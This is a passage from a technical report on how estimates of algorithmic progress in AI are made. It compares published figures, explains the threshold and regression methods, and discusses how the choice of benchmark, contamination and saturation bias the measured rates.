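# Uncertainty, selection effects and biases in estimates of algorithmic progress in AI

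## What an estimate of algorithmic progress says, and how far published figures differ

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the fall over time in the computing power that developers need to train a model of a given ability. Researchers usually state it as a yearly factor. At 3× a year, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the computation. The savings come from better model designs, training procedures and data. Most measures combine these, so some authors prefer the name "software progress". Published estimates range from barely more than 1× a year to several hundred. Forecasters use them to judge when AI systems will reach a given ability and how soon smaller developers will be able to match it. Much of the argument over whether AI research could speed itself up also depends on these estimates.

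### Compute, ability and the exchange rate between them

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, a language model's training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

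Ability is harder to measure, and many researchers use loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A loss of 3 corresponds to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens (e³ ≈ 20). Other researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. Benchmark scores are closer to what people care about, but each benchmark distinguishes models only within a limited range of ability, because very weak models all score about as well as guessing would and very strong ones all score near full marks.

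A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that links loss to the size of the model and of its training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, build on the version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, E is a floor that no model can get below, and the two fractions shrink as the model and the dataset grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) derives from Hoffmann's constants that the compute needed to reach a loss L, with the best split between parameters and data, is proportional to 1/(L − 1.69)^6.5. Cutting the part of the loss above the floor by a tenth therefore takes about twice the compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress rely on this conversion between loss and compute, so a new method that lowers the same part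 of the loss by a tenth with no extra compute counts as a 2× gain. This factor is usually called the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one at a stated level of performance.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) compares two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about seven and a half months later. The newer model took roughly 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about a tenth of what the older one took, and the two perform very similarly on benchmarks before any fine-tuning. A tenfold saving in that time would be 40× a year if it continued at the same rate, but one pair of models cannot establish that it would. The newer model is also more expensive to use when it reasons at length, because it writes many more tokens per answer, and training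 compute does not include that expense.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some starting date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that physical compute grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023 and that the algorithmic gain was about 22,000×, which makes effective compute 22 billion times larger. They call this a naive extrapolation, since their data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000×. Forecasters use the same multiplication to project future growth. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, multiply 1.5× a year for cheaper hardware by 2.5× for rising investment and 3× for algorithms, and round the product down to 10× a year.

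### Halving times and annual gains

Some authors report the yearly factor and others the halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed capability halves. (Many papers call it the doubling time of efficiency.) For a halving time of T months,

annual gain = 2^(12/T)

so 16 months is 1.7× a year, 8 months is 2.8× and 2 months is 64×. Because T sits in the denominator of an exponent, a month matters little at the slow end of the scale and a great deal at the fast end.

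Converting halving times to annual gains distorts error bars. A range of 8 months, give or take 6, is symmetric as a halving time, but the equivalent annual gains run from 1.8× to 64× around a central 2.8×. The 95% confidence interval from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extends further towards slow progress when expressed as a halving time (4.5 to 14.3 months around a central 8.4), but further towards fast progress when expressed as an annual gain (1.8× to 6.4× around 2.7×).

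The average of several estimates also depends on which measure is averaged. Suppose two equally good studies find halving times of 4 and 12 months, equivalent to gains of 8× and 2× a year. Averaging the months gives 8 months, or 2.8× a year; averaging the yearly factors gives 5×; averaging their logarithms gives 4×. The gap can be much larger with real data. Scher takes a weighted average of the logarithms of the trends at nine levels of capability and gets 57× a year. Applying the same weights to the yearly factors gives about 3,600×, nearly all of it from one level with an extremely steep trend. Logarithms are the safer choice because gains multiply from year to year, so their logarithms add.

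### From a set of models to a rate

The threshold method uses a fixed level of capability, such as a benchmark score, and the series of models that each reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The rate of progress is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied this method to image classifiers.

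The regression method uses every model in the sample, whatever its level, and fits one equation to all of them. In its simplest form:

capability = k × (ln compute + g × years) + constant

The slope k is the capability gained each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The rate g is the yearly growth of log efficiency, so efficiency grows by a factor of e^g each year. The rate d is the yearly growth of log training compute. Capability therefore rises by k(g + d) a year.

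*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides numbers for a worked example. It places 179 models on a single capability scale built from 38 benchmarks. On that scale, k averages 0.168 and capability at fixed compute rises by 0.297 a year. This gives g ≈ 0.297/0.168 ≈ 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, which is the paper's headline estimate of 6× a year. The most capable models as a group gain about 0.55 a year. Setting k(g + d) equal to 0.55 gives d ≈ 1.5, or compute growth of about 4.5× a year, which is consistent with the 4–5× that Sevilla and Roldán reported in 2024.

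Solving the relation for g gives g = (yearly growth in capability)/k − d. The annual gain is e^g, so an error in k changes g and has an exponential effect on the gain. Ho and Denain's team estimated k within three generations of Llama, Meta's family of open models. Llama 2 gave a k of 0.20 and an annual gain of 4×, while Llama 3.1 gave 0.12 and 20×. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, solve the same relation but measure capability by the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. They get g = 1.265, or about 3.5× a year.

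In this form, the equation also assumes that an improvement saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. Gundlach's team dispute this assumption.

### The published figures

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied regression to image classifiers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments instead, training models with each year's public recipe on each year's public dataset. In the table, pre-training means the long initial stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and post-training means everything after it, such as fine-tuning and training to reason. Where a study gives only one of the two units, the other is calculated with the formula above.

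| Estimate | Models from | Stage of training | Annual gain | Halving time | Interval for the annual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 (history) | 2012–2019 | Full training of image classifiers | 1.7× | 16 months | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 (history) | Decade to 2022 | Full training of image classifiers | 2.5× | 9 months | 1.4× to 8× (95%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 (history) | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | 2.7× | 8.4 months | 1.8× to 6.4× (95%) |
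| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 4.6 months | 1× to 50× (across three Llama families) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 2019–2025 | Mostly pre-training, some post-training | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 1.9× to 37× (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Pre-training and post-training | 16× (median) or about 60× (weighted mean) | 3 or 2 months | 2× to 200× (80%, around an overall judgement of 20×) |
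| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025, revised version | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | 2.1× | 11 months | 1.8× to 2.6× (one assumption varied by a quarter) |
| Patel and Han, 2026 | 2019–2025 | Pre-training, small runs | 1.57× | 18 months | 1.49× to 1.65× (one standard deviation) |

The three rows marked as history each cover either image classifiers or language models from before training models to reason became common. People still cite these estimates, usually as "about 3× a year", but they are weak evidence about current practice.

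The last column mixes several kinds of interval. Some are 95% confidence intervals. Scher's is a personal judgement, and the one from Gundlach's team shows only how the estimate changes when one assumption is varied. Patel and Han report one standard deviation, which usually covers about two thirds of the probability. A 95% interval would run from roughly 1.4× to 1.7× and would still exclude the central figure of every other language-model estimate in the table, so the noise their interval measures cannot explain the gap between their figure and the others. They say their figure is low partly because they trained models with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, and scored them on fairly easy questions. They also expect their true uncertainty to be larger than the interval, because they tuned few of the training settings.

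Agreement between two figures is also weak evidence that they measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months and argues that they describe three different things. The 7½-month figure comes from the falling price of running existing models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead pools a 3.22× annual gain derived from running costs with the 8.4-month halving time for pre-training, because the two are close. But the 90% interval around the 3.22× gain runs from 1.54× to 6.75×, which would overlap with most of the estimates in the table, so the match is little reason to treat the two as one quantity.

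The differences compound. Over five years, 1.57× a year becomes a little under 10×, 2.7× a year becomes about 140×, and 20× a year becomes 3.2 million×.

Anson Ho's 2026 survey for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, is the fullest attempt to reduce the literature to one number. Ho is first author of two of the estimates in the table. Across the pre-training studies in the survey, the error bars run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Part of that width comes from newer data. Recalculating the 2024 estimate on an updated dataset widens its interval to between 1.5× and 64×. The 2.23× a year that Ho quotes from Gundlach's team is from an earlier version of their paper. Ho's own best guess, counting all training compute including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. That is a halving time of 3.6 months, with an interval from about 2 to 12 months.

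Ho presents this as a judgement that could change from one day to the next, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as its GPT-3 from 2020, yet scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From that comparison Ho derives a gain of 2× to 5× a year, which supports rapid progress but falls short of 10×. At 10× a year, the gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, should be close to a millionfold, which Ho finds hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. Better data might explain the difference, as might improvements that save more compute the larger the training run, but Ho is not sure that these explanations are enough. The lower bound of 2× looks better supported than the central estimate of 10×.

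### The choices behind a figure

Anyone estimating algorithmic progress has to choose between estimating catch-up progress and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is what better algorithms contribute to capabilities that no model has yet had, and it may happen at a different speed. The estimator also has to choose a benchmark, a capability threshold, the scale of compute at which to compare methods, and an older method, or reference algorithm, to compare against.

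An experimenter who re-runs old methods must decide how carefully to tune them, because a badly tuned old method makes the new one look better than it is. Someone who works from published models has to choose which ones to include and find training compute figures for them, many of which are themselves estimates. The estimator then has to choose how to fit a trend line and calculate its uncertainty interval. The most capable models are mostly closed, meaning that their developers publish neither the weights nor the training compute, so the estimator must also work around the missing data and decide how far to trust what people inside the companies say about their own rate of progress. All of these decisions affect any later use of the estimate, whether to forecast when some capability will arrive, set a legal limit on training compute, or work out how much faster research would go if AI systems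 did it.

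## Deciding whether to measure cheaper training or new capabilities

Anyone with release dates, scores and compute figures can measure catch-up progress, and Scher's 16× and 60× a year are both estimates of it. Published models alone are not enough to measure frontier progress, because finding out what better algorithms contributed to a new capability requires a comparison with training runs that nobody carried out.

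### The missing training run

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* defines effective compute through a thought experiment about how much compute a developer would have needed to match the leading models of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012. Scaling up allows for more compute, the extra parameters and data that go with it, and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". The algorithmic gain is that amount of compute divided by the amount the 2018 models used. Nobody trained a 2012-style network on anything like that scale. If somebody had, comparing it with later models would be another measurement of catch-up.

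Hernandez and Brown estimated the growth in effective compute between 2012 and 2018, but they had to use a measure of cheaper training as a substitute for a measure of new capabilities. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs by the 25-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, which gave a 7.5-million-fold rise. They think the 25-fold figure is too low for this purpose because it leaves out AlexNet's own large advance on earlier systems. They also suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute. They guess that new capabilities might add a factor of 100 or more to the measured gain. This guess is hard to check, and such comparisons can become meaningless, since the gain is astronomical if the old method is brute-force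 search.

The usual workaround is to train the old method at several affordable sizes, fit a scaling law and extend the curve. Suppose the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to score 50 on some benchmark and the new one needs 10²³, a catch-up gain of 10×. With 10²⁵ FLOP, the new method scores 70, which no model has done before. If the old method's curve runs parallel to the new one's, the old method would need 10²⁶ FLOP to score 70, so the frontier gain is also 10×. If the old curve flattens out at 60, the old method would not reach 70 with any amount of compute. The regression equation given earlier assumes parallel curves, so it produces a single rate for both kinds of progress. The threshold method doesn't need that assumption, but it measures only catch-up.

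### Why the two rates may differ

Followers have advantages that the first developer lacked. They can train on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation). They also know that the goal is achievable, and often roughly how the first developer achieved it. Hernandez and Brown include a case in which OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 with a fifth of the compute, two months later. They treat it separately from field-wide trends because it was the work of one group, which could presumably skip the dead ends of its first attempt.

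Catch-up also looks fast when the first model to reach a capability level used more compute than it needed. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Anson Ho, in the Epoch AI survey, doubts that this reflects real software progress.

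Other considerations suggest that frontier progress is the faster of the two. If each further gain in capability requires a disproportionate increase in compute, a modest improvement in method can replace a very large amount of compute. Returns to compute diminish steeply when performance is measured by loss, but it is less clear that they do on practical tasks.

Ho and Denain's team estimated algorithmic progress by applying two methods to similar data. Their main method, which tries to leave out distilled models, gave a central estimate of 6× a year. Tracking the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute gave 10×. Distillation would make the second estimate higher, as it is here, but that method's results ranged from 2× to 400×, so the difference could easily be noise.

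### Improvements that save no compute

Some methods matter because training fails without them. Batch normalisation, for example, keeps the signals between a network's layers within a steady range. When Hernandez and Brown removed it from ShuffleNet, an efficient image classifier, they could not get the network to learn. They suspect more careful starting values would have fixed this, but in the set-up they tried, batch normalisation has no finite compute-equivalent gain because the version without it never reaches the threshold.

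Long inputs are a similar case for language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that the original Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, could in principle read text of any length, but its memory demands left the chips almost idle beyond a fairly short length. Later designs needed less memory. They lost some quality at first, but further changes recovered most of it. A benchmark of short questions would barely reflect any of this progress. Counting operations also misses much engineering work. Keeping thousands of chips busy as clusters grow takes constant effort, which makes larger training runs possible but leaves the FLOP per unit of ability unchanged.

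Instruction tuning teaches a model to respond helpfully to requests, and tool use lets it run code or search the web. Researchers can try to express the benefit of either in terms of compute by estimating how much larger a model would have to be to do as well without it. For some tasks no size would be enough, since no amount of training on old text will give a model today's news. The estimate can also change with scale. Ho thinks training on human preferences and training to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

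### The gain from reasoning training

Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) expresses its effect as an equivalent increase in pre-training compute. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pre-training compute an ordinary GPT model would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer was about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o, the model that o1 was probably built on. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

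A second comparison, between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave a central estimate of around a 10× gain, with a range of 1× to 100×. This estimate depends on the assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training.

The gain varies widely by task. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning training works best on questions with checkable answers, which make up most benchmarks, so 10× is probably too high for work in general. However, successive GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute, so the fitted curve overestimates the effect of compute and underestimates how much extra compute is needed to match a reasoning model.

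The larger difficulty is that reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking, so a total gain of 10× would be roughly 3× from each, multiplied together.

The compute needed to produce a token rises roughly with the square root of training compute, so an ordinary model with 10 times the training compute would use about 3.2 times as much per token. The reasoning model avoids that larger training run but writes 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so each answer takes about three to six times as much compute as the larger model would have used. A developer who expects to answer few questions saves compute overall, but one with hundreds of millions of users may not. An estimate based on training compute alone would be the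 same for both developers.

Reasoning training was also a single step, so its effect on an estimated annual rate depends on how many years the estimate covers. A one-off gain of 10× multiplies the annual rate by 3.2 over two years but by only 1.26 over ten. This may partly explain why estimates for 2023–2025 are so much higher than those for the previous decade.

### Falling prices

The price of running a model at a given level of ability is a third quantity, which people often quote as if it were algorithmic progress. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to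 11.5) and 11.7 on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for a software engineering test was 4.7, but it uses only 13 data points and its interval includes no decline.

To isolate the contribution of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues kept only open models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 4.6× a year for open models, or 3.2× after removing a 30% annual fall in hardware costs. The result for mathematics was almost the same. The widely quoted figure of 3× a year comes from these results, but it applies only to the models with the best combinations of price and score. When the sample includes every open model, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year, which is less than hardware costs fell. The adjusted figure is therefore 0.85×, with an interval from 0.43× to 1.7×.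 Gundlach and colleagues suggest, reasonably, that many developers optimise for other things, such as speed.

Other estimates show prices falling much faster. Epoch AI measured the price per token and found declines from 9× to 900× a year, depending on the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions fell 40× a year. It was $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. The steepest declines were the most recent, so they may not last. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) also gives 40× a year for "a given level of intelligence", but doesn't explain its method.

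Prices per token overstate the saving when newer models write more tokens per answer, which is one reason Gundlach and colleagues get lower figures. They also cover a later period and include nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. But they too find that the rate of decline depends on the level of performance, from 1.7× a year for the lowest range of GPQA Diamond scores to 31× for the highest.

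None of these figures measures how fast training efficiency improved. Prices depend on profit margins, hardware costs and how fully the seller uses its chips. These factors can affect training prices too. In a public contest, the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell 184-fold in under a year, from $2,323 to $12.60, whereas the FLOP needed for the same accuracy fell only 10-fold in four years.

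Even without those influences, the price would depend on the compute used to run a model, which can move in the opposite direction from the compute used to train it. A developer can train a small model on far more text than would be efficient, which takes more training compute for the ability gained but reduces the compute needed for every later answer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the 3× a year to distillation of ever better large models into small ones. For image classifiers, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to run a model halved every 13 to 15 months, close to their 16 months for training. But they had only two comparisons, and image classifiers, unlike language models, cannot improve an answer by writing thousands of extra tokens.

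The cost of running the best model available at the time rose by 3× to 18× a year. Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the improvement in GPQA Diamond scores over time with higher spending on running the models. Anyone who treats rising scores as frontier progress in training therefore risks crediting algorithms with gains that came from this spending.

### One innovation on three measures

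DistilBERT is a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, Google's BERT. According to the Epoch AI survey, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. At a threshold just below BERT's level, the catch-up gain is 1/0.03, or about 33×, if we exclude the compute used to train BERT. The compute needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so DistilBERT reduces that compute by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7×.

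The frontier gain is about 1×, because a developer whose best model is BERT can use distillation to make a cheaper version of BERT but not a better model. Distillation can sometimes help at the frontier, for instance when a large model generates training data for its successor. Ho thinks OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. But a sample full of distilled models will show rapid catch-up even if frontier models aren't improving.

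### Matching the measure to the question

A regulator who wants to know when a small company could train the equivalent of today's best model needs the catch-up rate. Distilled models belong in the sample as long as followers will have access to a stronger model. The rate covers only the compute the company would need, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that large training runs also require skilled engineers.

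Forecasting when the best models will gain a new ability requires the frontier rate, and the forecast is as uncertain as any extrapolation from a curve. A business deciding whether to automate a task needs the price per completed task and can ignore training compute.

The number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips could run depends on the compute used per task, so the relevant measure excludes hardware prices and profit margins. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses this measure. It counts better work on a task that AI can already do as a gain in efficiency, and counts only tasks that AI could not do before as new capability. Other economists count both as capability, so the same improvement in the code a model writes can raise the efficiency figure in one forecast and the capability figure in another.

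## Choosing a benchmark and a capability threshold

Measuring catch-up progress requires choosing a test and a score that counts as having caught up. In Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the estimated rate ranges from 2× to 30,000× a year depending on the score required on a single test scale. The paper is a detailed recent use of the threshold method and includes enough intermediate results to trace where such differences come from.

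### From scores to a rate

Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database, corrected a few figures that looked wrong, and kept only the models whose compute estimates Epoch AI rates as "Confident" or "Likely". Scher measured ability with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. In December 2025 the index averaged ten benchmarks covering knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and tool use. For models that can reason at length, Scher used the score at the highest reasoning setting.

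Scher set thresholds at 5-point intervals from 5 to 65. Fifteen models scored at least 45, for example, starting with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Scher kept only those that took less compute than every earlier model in the group, which left six. A line fitted to the logarithm of their compute over release date falls by 4.48 powers of ten a year, a factor of about 30,000. The same procedure gives a slope for every threshold except 65, where only one model remained.

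| Threshold | Models that reached it | Models on the line | Period of the line | Annual gain | Annual gain with one model dropped (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× | 9× to 22× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× | 1.2× to 10 million× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× | 8× to 13× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8.6× | 8× to 33× |
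| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× | 50× to 320× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× | 14× to 26× |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan – Sep 2025 | 26× | 21× to 9,500× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan – Sep 2025 | 17× | 9× to 17,000× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb – Sep 2025 | 30,000× | 3,300× to 210,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 2.1× | – |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 11× | – |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 5.7× | – |

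Finally, Scher averaged the slopes using weights chosen by judgement, with less weight on the two lowest thresholds and none on thresholds of 50 and above. The weighted mean of the logarithms is 1.76 powers of ten a year, or 57×, rounded to "60×" in the title. The median of all twelve slopes is 16×. Most of the gap between the mean and the median comes from the threshold of 45. Without it, the same weights give a mean of about 25×.

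The most extreme rates come from short periods. The line at 45 covers less than seven months and falls about 330-fold in that time, which is equivalent to 30,000× a year. At 50, the two models came out 36 days apart and differ in compute by only about 7%. If the first model's actual compute were twice the estimate, the rate would be about 2,400× a year instead of 2.1×.

The three lines that cover more than two years give 16×, 11× and 8.6×, close to the median. All three start with OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 21.5. An earlier model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 8.3 and would have started the line for a threshold of 5, but it has no compute estimate. GPT-4 surely took far more compute than a score of 5 requires, so that line starts too high and falls too fast. The problem is much smaller at a threshold of 20, which GPT-4 only just cleared. That line also has the most models, so its slope of 8.6×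 is probably the best supported in the table.

The twelve slopes are also not independent. Four of the lines start with GPT-4, and the five for thresholds from 30 to 50 all end on the same day in September 2025, so those five probably share their last model.

### Changing the sample

Keeping only the "Confident" compute estimates gives a weighted mean of 47× and a median of 13×. These are close to the main results, but the estimates at individual thresholds change a great deal. At a threshold of 10, the restriction removes GPT-4 and leaves two models on the line, and the rate falls from 70× to 1.15×. At a threshold of 20, the rate rises from 8.6× to 40× because the line now starts in July 2024.

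Admitting every model with any compute estimate raises the median from 16× to 70× but hardly moves the weighted mean, at 55×. Grok 4, xAI's next large model, becomes the first to reach 50, 55, 60 and 65, and models that took far less compute matched it within weeks. The rates at these thresholds therefore run from 145 million to 2.65 × 10¹⁶ times a year. Scher gave these thresholds no weight in the mean, but the median counts every threshold equally. A third of the rates are extreme, which makes the median less reliable here than it usually is with outliers.

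This is partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49.9, which counted towards the threshold of 45 but fell a tenth of a point short of 50. If it had scored 50, it would have started the line for that threshold in February 2025, and Grok 4 would probably not have been on that line.

Scher also dropped the models on each line one at a time and recalculated the line, since another model may take the dropped one's place. The last column of the table gives the results. At eight of the nine thresholds that carry weight, the rate stays at 7.8× or more whichever model is dropped. This is good evidence that no single model produces the high rates, but the ranges extend so high that the exercise lends little support to any particular figure.

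### The dispute over Grok 3 and Llama 3.1

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, raised two objections in the comments on Scher's post. The first was that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024, drove the results. Many people believe that both models used far more training compute than the best methods of the time required. Shah wanted separate estimates for catching up with models like these and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

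Scher replied that Llama 3.1-405B is on only one line, the one for a threshold of 25, and is not the most influential model there. Without Grok 3, the estimate at 45 is still more than 3,000× a year, and the thresholds from 30 to 40, whose lines include neither model, give 17× to 26×. A rerun without either model gave a weighted mean of 44× and a median of 16×. Shah accepted that the claim was wrong, but pointed out that a fall from 57× to 44× is large for the removal of two data points and is probably due entirely to Grok 3. The objection does not undermine the median, but the headline figure of 60× depends noticeably on one company's spending.

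Separate estimates would be more useful, but the compute used for most GPT, Claude and Gemini models is not public. Scher gave OpenAI's o1 as an example of a missing model. If included, it would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, and it plausibly took less compute, in which case the line at 45 would be less steep.

Shah's second objection was that the method is unreliable because its results range from 1.15× to 19,400×, or to 10¹⁶× with Grok 4 included, depending on choices that shouldn't matter much. Scher replied that the spread means we can't be confident in any one number, but that even most of the low results are above the 3× a year Scher had previously believed.

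That defence is weaker than it looks, because every model on a line took less compute than the one before. The method therefore cannot return a rate below 1×, and errors in the compute figures tend to push the result up. Some of the excess over 3× could be noise. The lines that cover two years are less affected by this noise, and their rates are also well above 3×. They support Scher's conclusion better than the average over all thresholds does.

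Ho, Denain and colleagues put their version of the threshold method, which gave a median of 10×, in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. Scher found this unconvincing, because the regression they preferred takes its value of k from only 12 Llama models. This is a fair criticism of the regression, but it doesn't make the threshold method more reliable.

By the end of the exchange, Shah and Scher held similar views. Shah agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress but still expected Scher's method to overestimate it. Later models are more likely to have been trained with the tests in mind and to reason at length, and test questions leak into training data over time. Dropping models one at a time cannot reveal these problems because they affect nearly all recent models.

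### How a benchmark can bias the rate

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near full marks. A small new model and a much more capable large one may then both score 95, so the small one is counted as having caught up when it hasn't. Saturation also shortens the time series, because testers stop running a benchmark once it is no longer informative. Artificial Analysis added AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, to its index in August 2025 and removed it the following January. It added IFBench, a test of following instructions, on the same day as AIME 2025 and dropped it ten months later because it was saturated (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

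Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. It can affect only models trained after the benchmark came out. Those that have seen the questions reach a given score with less compute than they would otherwise need, so the measured rate of algorithmic progress is too high.

Even without a leak, a developer can train towards the test by collecting or generating practice material that resembles a well-known benchmark. The score then rises by more than the model's usefulness does. In the Epoch AI survey, Anson Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. He says he can't be more precise than that.

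Even a modest bias of this kind can greatly inflate the estimated annual rate when a line covers a short period. Suppose contamination and practice together give the last model on a line an advantage equivalent to a doubling of compute. The line at 30 covers eight and a half months, so this advantage would multiply its annual rate by roughly 2.6. The multiplier would be about 1.3 for the line at 20, which covers 28 months.

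New benchmarks bias the comparison against old models. Two of the ten tests in Scher's version of the index, Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom, require models to work through tasks with tools, which hardly anyone was training models to do in 2023. GPT-4 did badly on tests it had not been prepared for, so a small model from 2025 could match its score without matching all its other abilities.

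In defence, Scher argues that the right test depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how cheaply a developer could match GPT-5.2 in late 2026, on the tasks people will care about then, should use recent benchmarks. But these benchmarks are a poor basis for estimating the compute needed to reproduce an older model's abilities as a whole.

Whether one model has matched another depends on the mix of tests, even when the models are of similar age. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting both score 42 on the index. Qwen3.5 27B leads by 55 to 46 on the tests of multi-step work with tools, but it scores −42 against GPT-5's −10 on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers.

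Smaller models of the same family follow the same pattern. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter version scores 27 on the index, up from 18 for its predecessor, but its score on the knowledge test rose only from −61 to −57. Large models remember more facts, so smaller models tend to catch up with them slowly on benchmarks of factual recall and quickly on benchmarks of reasoning or tool use. If an index averages both kinds of test, the measured rate of catch-up depends on how many of each it contains.

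The small models also use more compute per answer, which offsets part of their savings in training compute. The four smallest Qwen3.5 models each needed 230 to 390 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 86 million for the largest. Changing the reasoning setting alone can move a model past a threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 41 without extended reasoning and 49.9 with it. Scher does not consider this extra compute a serious problem, because completing a task usually costs little in absolute terms. Shah disagrees for economically useful work, where the cost can determine whether anyone uses the model.

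Nearly all these biases make catch-up progress look faster than it is, but it is hard to tell by how much because nobody has measured their combined effect on the slopes. The main exception is choosing a test of factual knowledge, which may show slower progress than most AI users see.

### Loss on a fixed text as an alternative

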